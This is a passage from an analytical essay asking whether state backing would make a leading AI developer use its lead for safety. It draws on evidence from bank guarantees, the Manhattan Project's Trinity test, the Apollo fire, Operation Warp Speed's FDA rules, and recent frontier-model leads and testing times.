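| 60 | 0 | +20 | Yes |
| 60 | 30 | +5 | Yes |
| 60 | 50 | −5 | No |

If cheaper borrowing raises the firm's future profits from 30 to 50, the guarantee tempts the firm to gamble but also gives it enough reason not to. That reason holds only if the firm loses its business when the project fails. If the state rescues the business as well, the second row applies again.

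A guarantee can also lead an unprotected competitor to take more risk. Suppose the competitor is offered a project that is equally likely to gain 100 or lose 80. The average gain is 10, but if failure would also cost the competitor 40 in future profits, it does better to refuse. If the protected firm then uses its cheap funding to take customers from the competitor, so that only 10 in future profits is at stake, the competitor does better to accept.

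### Competition and charter value

American deposit insurance long charged banks a fixed rate, whatever risks they took. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) asks why this system worked well for most of its fifty years and ran into major problems only in the early 1980s. He argues that banks had limited their risks to protect their valuable charters, until growing competition reduced the charters' value. With less to lose, banks bought riskier assets and held less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first.

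Keeley (1988) tested this in a working paper on 85 large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Their charter values, measured by comparing the market value of their assets with the book value, fell sharply in the 1970s and had only partly recovered by the mid-1980s. The decline was accompanied by more risk, as the theory predicts, though much else changed for American banks in those years.

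If Keeley is right, the same guarantee can be fairly harmless when a firm is comfortably profitable but dangerous when competition is fierce. A sponsor that guarantees an AI developer in a close race would be doing so in the more dangerous case.

### Protected banks and their competitors

The most useful study on rivals is *Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies* by Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011). The 2010 working paper version covers 5,443 banks in 30 countries in 2003. The researchers gave each bank a probability of rescue, based mostly on a rating agency's judgement of how likely outside support was. The top rating counted as 1 and the middle one as 0.5. Publicly owned banks counted as 1 and unrated private banks as 0.

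For each bank, they then added up its competitors' shares of the country's banking assets, weighting each share by that competitor's probability of rescue. If one competitor has 40 percent of the assets and a probability of rescue of 1, and another has 20 percent and a probability of 0.5, the protected share is 50 percent.

The table gives their estimates of how protection relates to three measures of risk, in percentage points of a bank's total assets. A bank is riskier if it has more problem loans, more risky assets or less equity (the owners' capital).

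| Comparison | Problem loans | Risky assets | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bank certain of rescue, compared with one that has no chance of it | −0.82 | −6.55 | +3.65 |
| Publicly owned bank, compared with a private bank that has no chance of rescue | +1.73 | +3.02 | +0.91 |
| Any bank, when protected private competitors gain 10 points of market share | +0.55 | +0.44 | −1.10 |

Private banks that could expect a rescue took less risk, which suggests that charter value outweighed moral hazard. Publicly owned banks had more problem loans and risky assets, though slightly more equity. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel suggest that public banks may care less about protecting their future profits. The result for private banks is less secure. When the researchers replaced the rescue probabilities with separate categories for each rating, top-rated private banks still held fewer risky assets and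 more equity, but their problem loans were no longer significantly lower.

Competitors took more risk on all three measures. The 0.55-point increase in problem loans is large, given that the average bank had 2.8 percent. *Banks without Parachutes*, an earlier theoretical paper by Hakenes and Schnabel, explains why competitors take more risk. A protected bank can borrow cheaply, so it expands. This raises the price of deposits and reduces its competitors' profit margins, so they have less to lose. The data fit this account: a 10-point increase in the protected share went with interest margins 0.19 to 0.34 points lower, compared with an average margin of 2.7 percent.

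A rough calculation shows how the two effects might combine. Suppose a private bank with a fifth of a country's banking assets goes from no protection to certain rescue. By these estimates, its own problem loans would fall by 0.82 points, but those of every competitor would rise by about 1.09 points. Problem loans across the banking system would therefore rise by about 0.7 points.

These estimates compare different banks in a single year, so they can't show what would happen if a government newly protected one of them. Governments may be more willing to rescue banks that are already sound, which would make protection look safer than it is. Countries with many protected banks may also have weaker banking systems for other reasons. When banks were compared only with others in the same country to allow for this, competitors of protected banks still had more problem loans and risky assets, but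 the difference in equity was no longer statistically significant.

### Germany's guarantees

Germany provides a better test, because a legal dispute ended its guarantees and no financial crisis was under way. Until 2001 the state guaranteed the debts of the savings banks, which belong to local governments. Commercial banks complained that this was unfair, and in July 2001 the European Union ordered Germany to phase the guarantees out by 2005.

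Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, matched the savings banks with their business borrowers from 1996 to 2006. After the decision to end their guarantee, the savings banks dropped their riskiest borrowers and became stricter with new ones. The average borrower's Z-score, a measure of financial health based on company accounts, improved by 7.5 percent. The average loan shrank by 17.2 percent, and the remaining borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more in interest despite being safer. The change was largest at the savings banks that had been riskiest before. Borrowers at a comparison group of German banks that had never had the guarantee showed no such improvement and tended to become riskier as the economy weakened.

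The German savings banks kept their public owners and lost only the guarantee, and they became more careful. This is good evidence of moral hazard. It also helps to interpret the international study, which counted every publicly owned bank as fully protected, making it impossible to separate the effect of public ownership from that of protection.

The same ruling had the opposite effect on the Landesbanken, large regional banks that do wholesale and international business and lost their guarantee at the same time. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2011) compared their lending with that of private banks that had no guarantee. The 2014 version reports that the Landesbanken lent to riskier borrowers after 2001, and that the shift was greatest at those that expected to lose the most charter value.

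The difference probably arose because the savings banks had more left to protect. Each has its own territory, so they don't compete with one another, and they get most of their money from local depositors. Their business therefore remained valuable without the guarantee. The Landesbanken raised money by selling bonds, and without state support their credit ratings fell and borrowing became more expensive. They could also keep issuing guaranteed bonds until 2005, which may have encouraged them to borrow and lend as much as possible before then.

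The experience of the Landesbanken suggests that withdrawing state support to discipline an AI developer could encourage it to take more risks. A developer whose value comes mostly from the state has little left to protect once the support ends, and if the state gives years of notice, the developer can use the remaining time to gamble.

### Disputes about charter value

Later studies disagree about whether more valuable banks take less risk. De Nicolò's *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents* (2025) examines American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023 and finds that those with higher charter value held less capital and were more likely to become insolvent. De Nicolò therefore rejects the charter-value hypothesis for this sample. The paper also finds that banks are worth more when they earn more from government guarantees or from power over prices.

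One possible explanation is that a bank's market value partly reflects the profits investors expect from risky business. A high value would then be a sign of risk-taking rather than a reason for the bank to avoid risk. The same problem would arise with an AI developer, whose valuation may be high because investors expect it to move fast.

Studies that measure a bank's market power over depositors, instead of its market value, tend to support Keeley. *Bank Risk Taking* finds that American banks with more of this power take significantly less credit risk. Gabriel, Li and Uppal (2025) used the Federal Reserve's confidential loan records to study how banks responded to unexpected changes in interest rates. When rates rise, a bank with loyal depositors can keep paying them little, so its deposit business becomes more valuable. Those banks reduced their risk-taking more than others did. This evidence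 is more convincing than a simple comparison of rich and poor banks because the researchers compared different banks' lending to the same borrower at the same time.

Jokipii (2009) found that between 1986 and 2008, each extra unit of charter value came with a smaller increase in bank capital than the last. If the same is true of AI developers, backing a company that is already very valuable would make it only slightly more cautious.

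### From banks to AI developers

The banking evidence applies most directly to ordinary business failures. An AI developer that has borrowed heavily to build data centres can go bankrupt, and a government that depends on its technology may rescue it even without having signed a guarantee. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel estimated that in 2003, banks holding about two-thirds of British banking assets could expect a rescue, though the country had no publicly owned banks. Whether AI developers could expect one became a public question in 2025, in a dispute over a federal backstop for AI investment.

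The effect on competitors probably carries over to AI as well. A state-backed developer with cheap finance can cut its prices and outbid its rivals for researchers. As a rival's expected profits fall, it has less to lose by releasing a system after less testing. In Jensen and colleagues' compute model, a rival also cuts corners, but it does so because it has a smaller chance of winning a single prize. In banking the pressure comes from lower everyday profits, so a similar pressure could affect AI developers even if no race has a final winner.

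The analogy with banks doesn't hold for a disaster that destroys the state-backed developer, because no guarantee can cover that loss. But a guarantee may still make such a disaster more likely, since the same shortcut can cause both small and large failures. Suppose a developer gains 5 by skipping some safety tests. Doing so creates a 10 percent chance of an ordinary failure that costs the developer 50, and a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the developer, which is worth 200. The expected losses are 5 and 2, a total of 7, so the developer runs the tests. If the state covers 30 of the ordinary loss, the expected losses fall to 2 and 2, a total of 4, so the developer skips the tests, which adds a 1 percent chance of catastrophe.

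Charter value still discourages risk-taking in this example. If the developer were worth 400, its expected loss from catastrophe would be 4, and it would run the tests even with the guarantee. But if the catastrophe would cost the public 100,000, skipping the tests has an expected public cost of 1,000, which the developer ignores because it counts only its own destruction.

Charter value also gives an AI developer less reason to pause than to avoid gambles. A bank can usually protect its future profits by lending cautiously, but a developer that pauses may lose the lead its profits depend on, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

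Banks also operate under rules that limit the damage from moral hazard, such as minimum capital requirements. Keeley thought fixed-rate deposit insurance was not viable without regulation. A sponsor that guaranteed an AI developer would need similar rules, but it is much harder to measure whether an AI system is safe than whether a bank has enough capital.

The sponsor could preserve some discipline by keeping the developer's systems running and protecting its customers, while letting the shareholders lose their money and replacing the managers. The people who took the risk would then still lose their future profits. The threat would restrain them only if they believed in advance that the sponsor would carry it out, and a government that considers the company vital to national security may be reluctant to remove its managers in the middle of a race.

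## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed

The last step of the claim, that the sponsor lets the developer it backs slow down, is hard to test on AI developers because their race is still under way. Three finished American programmes provide a fuller record: the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb; Apollo, which landed people on the Moon; and Operation Warp Speed, which paid for Covid-19 vaccines. The useful questions about each are who the rival was, how large the lead was, what the sponsor wanted, who could stop the work and what happened to safety.

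The state ran the Manhattan Project and Apollo itself, and Operation Warp Speed paid several competing companies at once. None of the three involved a government picking the leading private company and backing it against the others, so they are better evidence about state sponsors than about companies backed in that way.

### The race against Germany

American work on the bomb began out of fear of a German one. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German physicists knew as much as American ones. Also in 1942, according to Maag and Rohrer's *Project Trinity, 1945-1946*, a committee advised President Roosevelt that a fast programme costing up to $100 million might produce a weapon by July 1944. The work took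 a year longer and cost about $2 billion.

The money produced an enormous lead, partly because Germany dropped out of the race. In 1942 German officials concluded that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare during the war, and they kept their programme at the scale of research.

American leaders were slow to accept that they were ahead. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't treat this as final while definite possibilities remained on the other side. In February the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race, but by June he was speaking of the race in the past tense.

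The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies across Europe, found better evidence in November 1944, when it captured German papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, later called these "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons, as quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The first American test was still eight months away. But Groves doesn't seem to have been fully convinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the German materials and scientists.

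Groves had good reason to be hard to convince that there was no race, because wrongly believing this might lose the war, whereas wrongly believing in a race would waste money. Anyone in charge of a state-backed AI developer would face a similar choice. Always assuming the worst about rivals wouldn't solve the problem, because the sponsor may be worrying about the wrong one. Houghton, who studied American atomic intelligence, found that analysts eventually judged the German programme correctly but expected the first Soviet bomb almost four years later than it came.

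### Why the work did not slow down

By the end of 1944, Germany had no hope of catching up with the Manhattan Project. This is the kind of lead that state backing is supposed to give an AI developer so that it has time for safety, but the project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, was the only scientist to leave when it became clear that Germany was out of the race. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

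*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay Rotblat wrote decades later, gives his colleagues' reasons for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others thought the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Most, in his view, were content to let other people decide what to do with their work.

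Curiosity and ambition don't fade when a rival falls behind. Secrecy at Los Alamos also made it harder to organise a slowdown. The head of intelligence there insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, and Rotblat and his superior agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Rotblat also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This is one man's memory after forty years, but if it is accurate, the head of the project had chosen the Soviet Union as the next rival before he was sure that Germany had stopped pursuing a bomb.

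The usual reply is that the war with Japan gave the project a new and better reason to hurry. This is a strong reply, because the war was killing large numbers of people every week, and a bomb that might end it in August was worth more than one that might end it in December. Many scientists left Los Alamos soon after Japan surrendered, which suggests that the war, and not just momentum, had kept them there.

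The Manhattan Project began as insurance against a German bomb. When Germany turned out not to have one, the US government still wanted the weapon to end the war with Japan, and that aim set the pace even though Japan was nowhere near building a bomb of its own. The chance to end a war sooner is a strong reason to hurry, and it can make even a leader with no rival in sight choose speed. It may justify the decision to continue the project, but it also shows why a sponsor with good motives might refuse to use a lead for safety.

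The same lead might have allowed a pause in peacetime. The Manhattan Project is not evidence either way, because the United States was at war throughout the bomb's development.

### The Trinity test

The war with Japan is a weaker explanation for the exact date of the first test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945. The original date was 4 July. On 14 June the director of Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer, moved it to between 13 and 23 July. On 30 June the planners made 16 July the earliest date, although the forecast was better for 18 and 19 July. Maag and Rohrer attribute the choice of 16 July to diplomacy, because the Allied conference at Potsdam was about to begin and President Truman needed the result as soon as possible.

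CDC's *The Trinity Test*, a chapter in a draft history of releases from Los Alamos, describes the bargaining over the test date. Groves asked for 14 July, and the test team wanted 17 July. On 7 July Oppenheimer told Groves that the 16th was the earliest possible date because the parts wouldn't be ready sooner. The project's meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, had first chosen 18 to 21 July as the best period. The sponsor got a later date than it wanted, but an earlier one than either the team or the forecaster preferred. Truman had also delayed the Potsdam meeting until he knew the result, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

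The weather mattered because of fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air. According to Groves, whose account the laboratory history *Los Alamos* repeats, the physicist Joseph Hirschfelder first raised fallout as a real problem only six months before the test. In June 1945 Hirschfelder and John Magee warned that dust might fall on nearby towns and force their evacuation. Hirschfelder later said very few people had believed them.

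According to papers published by the National Security Archive (2024), in June a Los Alamos doctor, James Nolan, took Groves a plan for radiation monitoring and evacuation. Nolan recalled that Groves asked whether he was a "Hearst propagandist", a reference to the newspaper owner. Groves worried that an evacuation would attract reporters and expose the project. He approved the plan after a more senior doctor, Stafford Warren, intervened, mainly to avoid legal trouble.

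The planners took real precautions, but prepared them in a hurry. Army agents tried to list everyone living within 40 miles. Up to 160 soldiers waited with vehicles, tents and enough supplies for 450 people for two days. Nolan's plan had assumed a limit of 5 roentgens of radiation per person in one exposure, when the safety standard was 0.1 a day. About a week before the test, Oppenheimer approved a rule that called for evacuation only if people's total dose reached 60 to 100 roentgens.

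On the night of the test, any one of four people could call it off, according to Bainbridge (1976), *Final Preparations for Rehearsals and Test*. They were Oppenheimer, Hubbard, Groves's deputy Thomas Farrell, and Kenneth Bainbridge himself, the test director. Rain delayed the test by an hour and a half. But all four worked for the project, and none was a doctor. The head of the medical group reported to Bainbridge.

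The army's search for residents missed the Ratliffs, two grandparents and their grandson. They lived about 20 miles away, near a canyon where a lot of the dust came down. Los Alamos doctors later estimated that the family received 47 roentgens in two weeks, more than thirty times what the doctors' own standard allowed. Even if the monitors had known about the family, that dose would have been too low to trigger an evacuation. The estimate leaves out anything they swallowed, though their drinking water ran off a tin roof into a cistern and it rained the night after the test.

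Warren told Groves that the dust had been potentially a very serious hazard over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. In a private letter to Nolan, he wrote, "Boy what a narrow escape." He thought the steady wind they had originally planned for would have killed many people. Waiting for the forecaster's preferred weather might have made things worse, so the harm can't be blamed on the Potsdam date alone. The deeper problem was that the planners tested with people living downwind, without knowing what weather was safe. Louis Hempelmann, who ran the medical group, said years later that "we just assumed we got away with it". The National Cancer Institute has since estimated that fallout could account for 9.7 percent of thyroid cancers among New Mexico's 1945 population.

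The project took more care over a danger that also threatened its own staff. The physicist Edward Teller had suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. According to the CDC, Hans Bethe and others studied this intensively and calculated a safety factor of at least 60. In several of the race models, developers are careful because a disaster would hurt them too. That describes how the Trinity planners handled the risk of igniting the atmosphere much better than how they handled the risk to the ranchers.

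### The Apollo fire

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. NASA started behind the Soviet Union, which had put the first satellite and the first man into orbit. For most of the 1960s nobody in the United States knew exactly how the two programmes compared.

On 27 January 1967 a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. They were due to make the first crewed Apollo flight less than four weeks later.

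The board that investigated couldn't determine what ignited the fire, though it thought an electrical arc was the most likely source. It did conclude, in NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, that the crew were breathing pure oxygen at above normal air pressure, close to wiring and many materials that could burn. They couldn't open the inner hatch against the pressure inside. No fire, rescue or medical team was standing by, because the organisations responsible had failed to identify the test as hazardous.

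The board also found that 113 significant engineering orders were still outstanding when the contractor delivered the spacecraft, and 623 more followed. Staff went ahead with the test on an oral agreement, without signing the list of things that had to be done first. They received 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure on the evening before the fire, too late to learn them properly, but the board concluded that the revisions didn't contribute to the accident.

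The board did not list the deadline as a cause in any of its findings, though the programme appears to have been in a hurry. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968) instead concludes that NASA's years of using pure oxygen successfully had led to "overconfidence and complacency".

If haste caused the fire, more slack would have helped. But if complacency caused it, NASA might have spent any extra months on something else, because it didn't know the test was dangerous. Similarly, a leading AI developer can use slack only to address dangers that somebody has noticed, and a long run of success makes them harder to notice. That would be a particular risk for a champion, which has usually had more success than anyone else.

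### A halt of twenty months

The first crewed Apollo flight, Apollo 7, launched on 11 October 1968, more than twenty months after the Apollo 1 fire. In the meantime, NASA fitted a hatch that astronauts could open outwards in seconds, removed much of the flammable material, added nitrogen to the cabin air used on the launch pad, and flew three missions without crews. NASA had paused crewed flights, the activity that endangered people, while the rest of the programme continued.

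This is the clearest case in which a sponsor with a rival and a deadline allowed a long delay for safety. Several things made the delay easier. Three astronauts had died very publicly, so nobody could treat the danger as speculative. The Soviet Union also launched no crews for eighteen months after the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in the crash of his Soyuz 1 spacecraft in April 1967.

The deadline also left time for a halt, because the fire happened almost three years before the end of the decade. The sponsor had promised a landing by then, and landing a year early would not have been worth much more. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, with about five months to spare. If the fire had happened in January 1969, a halt of the same length would have missed the deadline, and the sponsor would have had much more reason to object. A fixed and distant target may therefore be safer than an instruction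 to stay as far ahead as possible, if it leaves time to deal with accidents.

The board that investigated the fire was not independent of the programme. *Chariots for Apollo* explains that NASA's leaders chose the board and put Floyd Thompson, the director of a NASA research centre, in charge. One member, the astronaut Frank Borman, later commanded Apollo 8 and so had an unusually strong interest in getting the answer right. *Moonport*, a history of the launch facilities, records that the board submitted its formal report to NASA's administrator, James Webb, on 5 April 1967.

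An internal board could still be severe, partly because its findings were going to be public and Congress was holding its own hearings. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo Accident* (1967) records the committee questioning the president of North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft. But outside scrutiny didn't only encourage caution. In its 1968 report the same committee said it would pay particular attention to the accident's effect on schedules and cost, and to how well NASA's management changes had worked.

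### Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon

In August 1968, George Low, the manager of the spacecraft programme, proposed sending Apollo 8 around the Moon in December. No crew had yet flown in the redesigned spacecraft. The original plan was to test the lunar module, the landing craft, in Earth orbit, but the module was late. Low's proposal would keep the programme moving without it.

American intelligence had also reported that the Soviet Union might send cosmonauts around the Moon before the end of the year. In September an uncrewed Soviet craft, Zond 5, flew around the Moon and returned to Earth. The late lunar module and the deadline were probably enough to justify the new plan, but the Soviet reports made it easier to approve and harder to postpone.

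The risks of Apollo 8 were considerable. The Saturn V rocket had flown only twice, never with a crew, and on its second flight two engines had shut down early. Without a lunar module, the crew had no backup engine if the main one failed in lunar orbit. (In 1970 the crew of Apollo 13 survived an explosion by using their lunar module as a lifeboat.) But NASA waited for Apollo 7 to succeed before making the final decision in November to send Apollo 8 to the Moon. Apollo 8 launched on 21 December 1968 and returned safely six days later.

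One success doesn't show that the risk was small. The decision also makes the halt less reassuring, because NASA took this risk less than two years after the fire. The deaths had persuaded it to wait, but the prospect that the Soviet Union would send a crew around the Moon first, which it never did, helped persuade NASA to hurry again. Race models would predict this behavior from a developer that thinks its rival is close, whether or not it is.

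### How Warp Speed bought time

The American government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020. It was mainly a race against the virus, but countries were also competing for prestige, and President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November. GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, says in *COVID-19* (2020) that developing a vaccine typically takes about ten years or longer. Warp Speed aimed to shorten this by doing key steps at the same time.

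By October 2020 the government had announced support for six vaccines. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) notes that officials deliberately chose candidates that work in different ways. Companies overlapped phases of their trials and ran some animal studies alongside trials in people. They also began manufacturing doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

Suppose a vaccine's trials take eight months and manufacturing takes six. A company that waits for the trial results before it starts manufacturing can deliver after fourteen months, or after eight if it does both at once. Adding two months of safety checks to the faster schedule would bring it to ten months, still four months faster than waiting for the results. If the vaccine had a 50 percent chance of failing and the doses made before the results cost $1 billion, the expected loss from wasted doses would be $500 million.

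A company might not take that gamble with its own money, so the state took it instead. The risk was financial, because a failed vaccine sitting in a warehouse harms nobody. Unlike the bank guarantees, which made dangerous lending cheaper, this public money paid for speed that didn't require cutting the trials short.

Public money didn't remove the companies' financial interest in approval, however. A company that stood to earn $2 billion from an approved vaccine still had a reason to present weak evidence as strong, whoever paid for the factory. Neither the company nor Warp Speed decided whether the vaccine was safe, which kept this temptation in check.

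### The vaccine makers' pledge and the two-month rule

That decision belonged to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said the agency had drawn "a very bright line" between itself and Warp Speed. The FDA would give technical advice, but it wouldn't run the programme.

The first serious test came in September 2020. The trial of the AstraZeneca vaccine stopped worldwide after a participant became ill, without the deaths that had preceded the Apollo halt. The government had promised up to $1.2 billion for this vaccine, one of the front-runners, but the American part of the trial remained on hold for almost seven weeks while the FDA examined the case.

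On 8 September, nine vaccine makers pledged to ask for approval or emergency authorisation only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. They had a commercial reason to do this, since many people were saying they wouldn't take a rushed vaccine. The pledge also reassured each company that the others wouldn't apply early to get ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain this kind of joint restraint when they can see what their rivals are doing, and an application to the FDA is hard to hide.

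In October the FDA published its conditions for emergency authorisation. Companies had to follow at least half of their trial participants for at least two months after the last dose. Most harmful reactions to vaccines appear within weeks. The rule made authorisation before the election practically impossible. The White House had resisted it, and Trump called it a "political hit job", but the FDA kept it. Pfizer and BioNTech applied on 20 November and received authorisation on 11 December. Moderna received authorisation a week later.

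The wait did harm, because more than a thousand Americans a day were dying of Covid-19 by the middle of November, and some critics thought the FDA should have moved faster. But Pfizer announced its first results only eleven days before it applied for authorization, so the follow-up rule probably caused less delay than people claimed in the political argument over it.

### Why the judge mattered more than the lead

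Set side by side, these decisions don't fit the idea that the leader with the most slack will be the most careful.

| Decision | Position against the rival | Who judged safety | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity test, July 1945 | Germany had surrendered without a bomb | The project's own scientists and officers | The test went ahead with families living downwind |
| Apollo rehearsal, January 1967 | Uncertain | NASA and its contractor | Nobody identified the test as hazardous |
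| Return to crewed flight, 1967–68 | Uncertain, but Soviet crews had also stopped flying | A NASA board, with Congress watching | A halt of twenty months after three deaths |
| Vaccine authorisation, late 2020 | Russia had already approved a vaccine | The FDA | Companies waited for two months of follow-up |

Of the three programmes, the Manhattan Project had the widest lead and gave the public the least protection. Operation Warp Speed was behind by one measure, since Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020 before completing a large trial, but the FDA did not lower its own standard in response.

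One reason is that the FDA lost nothing if Warp Speed missed its target. Bainbridge had to carry out the Trinity test and also decide whether it was safe. The FDA's officials only had to decide whether a vaccine was safe, and they knew that people would blame them if one they had authorised turned out to be harmful.

The other reason is that the two-month rule applied to every company, like the common rule in Gan's model, so a company could wait without losing its place, even if it had no lead. But the FDA couldn't bind companies in Russia or China, and neither could a domestic AI regulator.

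A regulator needs more than the label "independent" to resist political pressure. The president can dismiss the FDA's commissioner, and in March 2020, under similar political pressure, the agency authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 on weak evidence. It withdrew the authorisation in June. GAO's 2020 report called for more transparency about such decisions. By October it was much harder to bend the rules quietly, because the FDA had published its conditions for authorising a vaccine in advance, outside experts were going to discuss the data in public, and the companies had pledged to wait.

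A lead may also help an independent judge keep its authority. Russia's vaccine approval threatened American pride but not security. If Trump had believed that a two-month wait would give another country a lasting military advantage, he might have overruled the FDA or replaced its leaders, and Congress might have supported him. Sponsors of AI developers do believe that delay could have consequences like this. It may therefore be best to have both a lead and an independent judge, but of the two, only the lead failed when tried alone.

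People who propose state AI programmes tend to focus on the speed of these projects more than on the refusals. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), Sebastien Laye wants the government to set benchmarks, coordinate compute and provide security, but he doesn't mention a regulator that could say no.

### How far the comparisons go

The FDA could be firm because it had a well-tested way to measure harm. The main Pfizer and Moderna trials each compared vaccine and placebo groups totaling tens of thousands of people. No comparably good test exists for whether a very capable AI system will stay under control. The Trinity doctors had a similar problem, because nobody had ever measured the fallout from a nuclear explosion. An independent doctor might have insisted on a lower threshold for evacuation or a more thorough search for residents, but couldn't have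 known where the dust would fall.

A vaccine also does nothing until someone injects it, so companies could safely manufacture it before the trials finished. An AI system can act while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. The equivalent of early manufacturing would be building data centres while safety work continues, not training and running a more dangerous system in the hope that it passes later. An independent judge would need to have a say before some kinds of AI training and testing, not only before release.

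Even good trials miss rare harms. The United States authorised the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in February 2021 and paused its use in April, after doctors found six cases of an unusual blood clot among nearly seven million vaccinated people. A trial of tens of thousands of people had almost no chance of detecting a side effect that rare. The pause worked because each injection was a separate event and doctors could stop giving more. If a single failure of an AI system could cause a catastrophe, a regulator couldn't rely on finding rare failures after release.

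## What AI developers did when they were ahead

Since 2023, several developers have led the field for a time without a government's help, because of their own research, money or luck. Their conduct while ahead is evidence about the third step of the claim, that a state-backed developer uses its extra time for safety. They answered to investors and customers but had no state sponsor, so if they raced while ahead, a sponsor's demands can't explain it.

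### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had the highest score for about a year. No later model has held first place for a third as long, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder. OpenAI's o1 came closest, at just over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and first place changed hands 17 times between then and June 2026. The median model held it for about seven weeks.

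Seven weeks is a rough estimate of how long a leader can typically keep a finished model to itself before a rival catches up. In half of the cases the rival would catch up sooner, and the leader couldn't know in advance whether its case was one of them. The estimate may be too low for a company that replaces its own best model, because the old model's time on top then ends while the company is still ahead.

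Other rivals are further behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Since GPT-4, no model has stayed in first place for as long as the six-month delay that Situational Awareness considers, though the average American lead over China is one month longer than that delay.

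### Testing times at OpenAI

The longest lead on the index followed an unusually long period of testing. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), so OpenAI had about seven months to test and adjust the model before releasing it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models. Some had less than a week with o3, the successor to o1. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

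Testing got shorter as leads did, as we would expect if the claim were true. But OpenAI didn't know in 2022 that GPT-4 would stay ahead for a year, so a known lead can't be why it tested for so long. It also had no popular chatbot to keep up to date until ChatGPT came out that November. Automated tests may also explain some of the later shortening, although they wouldn't help with a danger that takes people two months to notice.

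### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them, while Anthropic built stronger safeguards against misuse. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports a post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed this delay among nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. He wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

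The size of that lead is Amodei's own estimate, because public rankings mostly cover models already on sale. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, examined an early version of Mythos. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the length of task that the model could complete half the time at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tests can measure. This is strong evidence that Mythos was very capable, but it doesn't show how far Anthropic was ahead of its rivals.

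If Amodei's estimate is right, this is the best example of a leader using its lead for safety. No accident forced the decision, and four months is longer than any model except GPT-4 has led Epoch's index. The delay probably did some good. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The partners had part of the intervening eight months to look for such flaws before a comparable tool was available elsewhere.

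But Anthropic delayed a release, which is different from slowing development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* separates the two because a developer can keep a model from the public while its capabilities grow as fast as before. The developer can even use the unreleased model in its own research. Customers then see a smaller lead, but the lead inside the company may be growing. Holding back a release is the right remedy for the danger of public misuse, but it does much less to reduce the danger that a developer loses control of a system during training or internal use.

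A developer that delays a release may also lose less of its lead to some rivals than to others. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. They save compute by training on the outputs of American models and reusing methods that American companies have already proved. If American developers held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might not shrink at all. A domestic rival with its own advanced research would be less affected by the delay and could win customers who would otherwise have used the delayed model.

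### A promise to pause that depends on a lead

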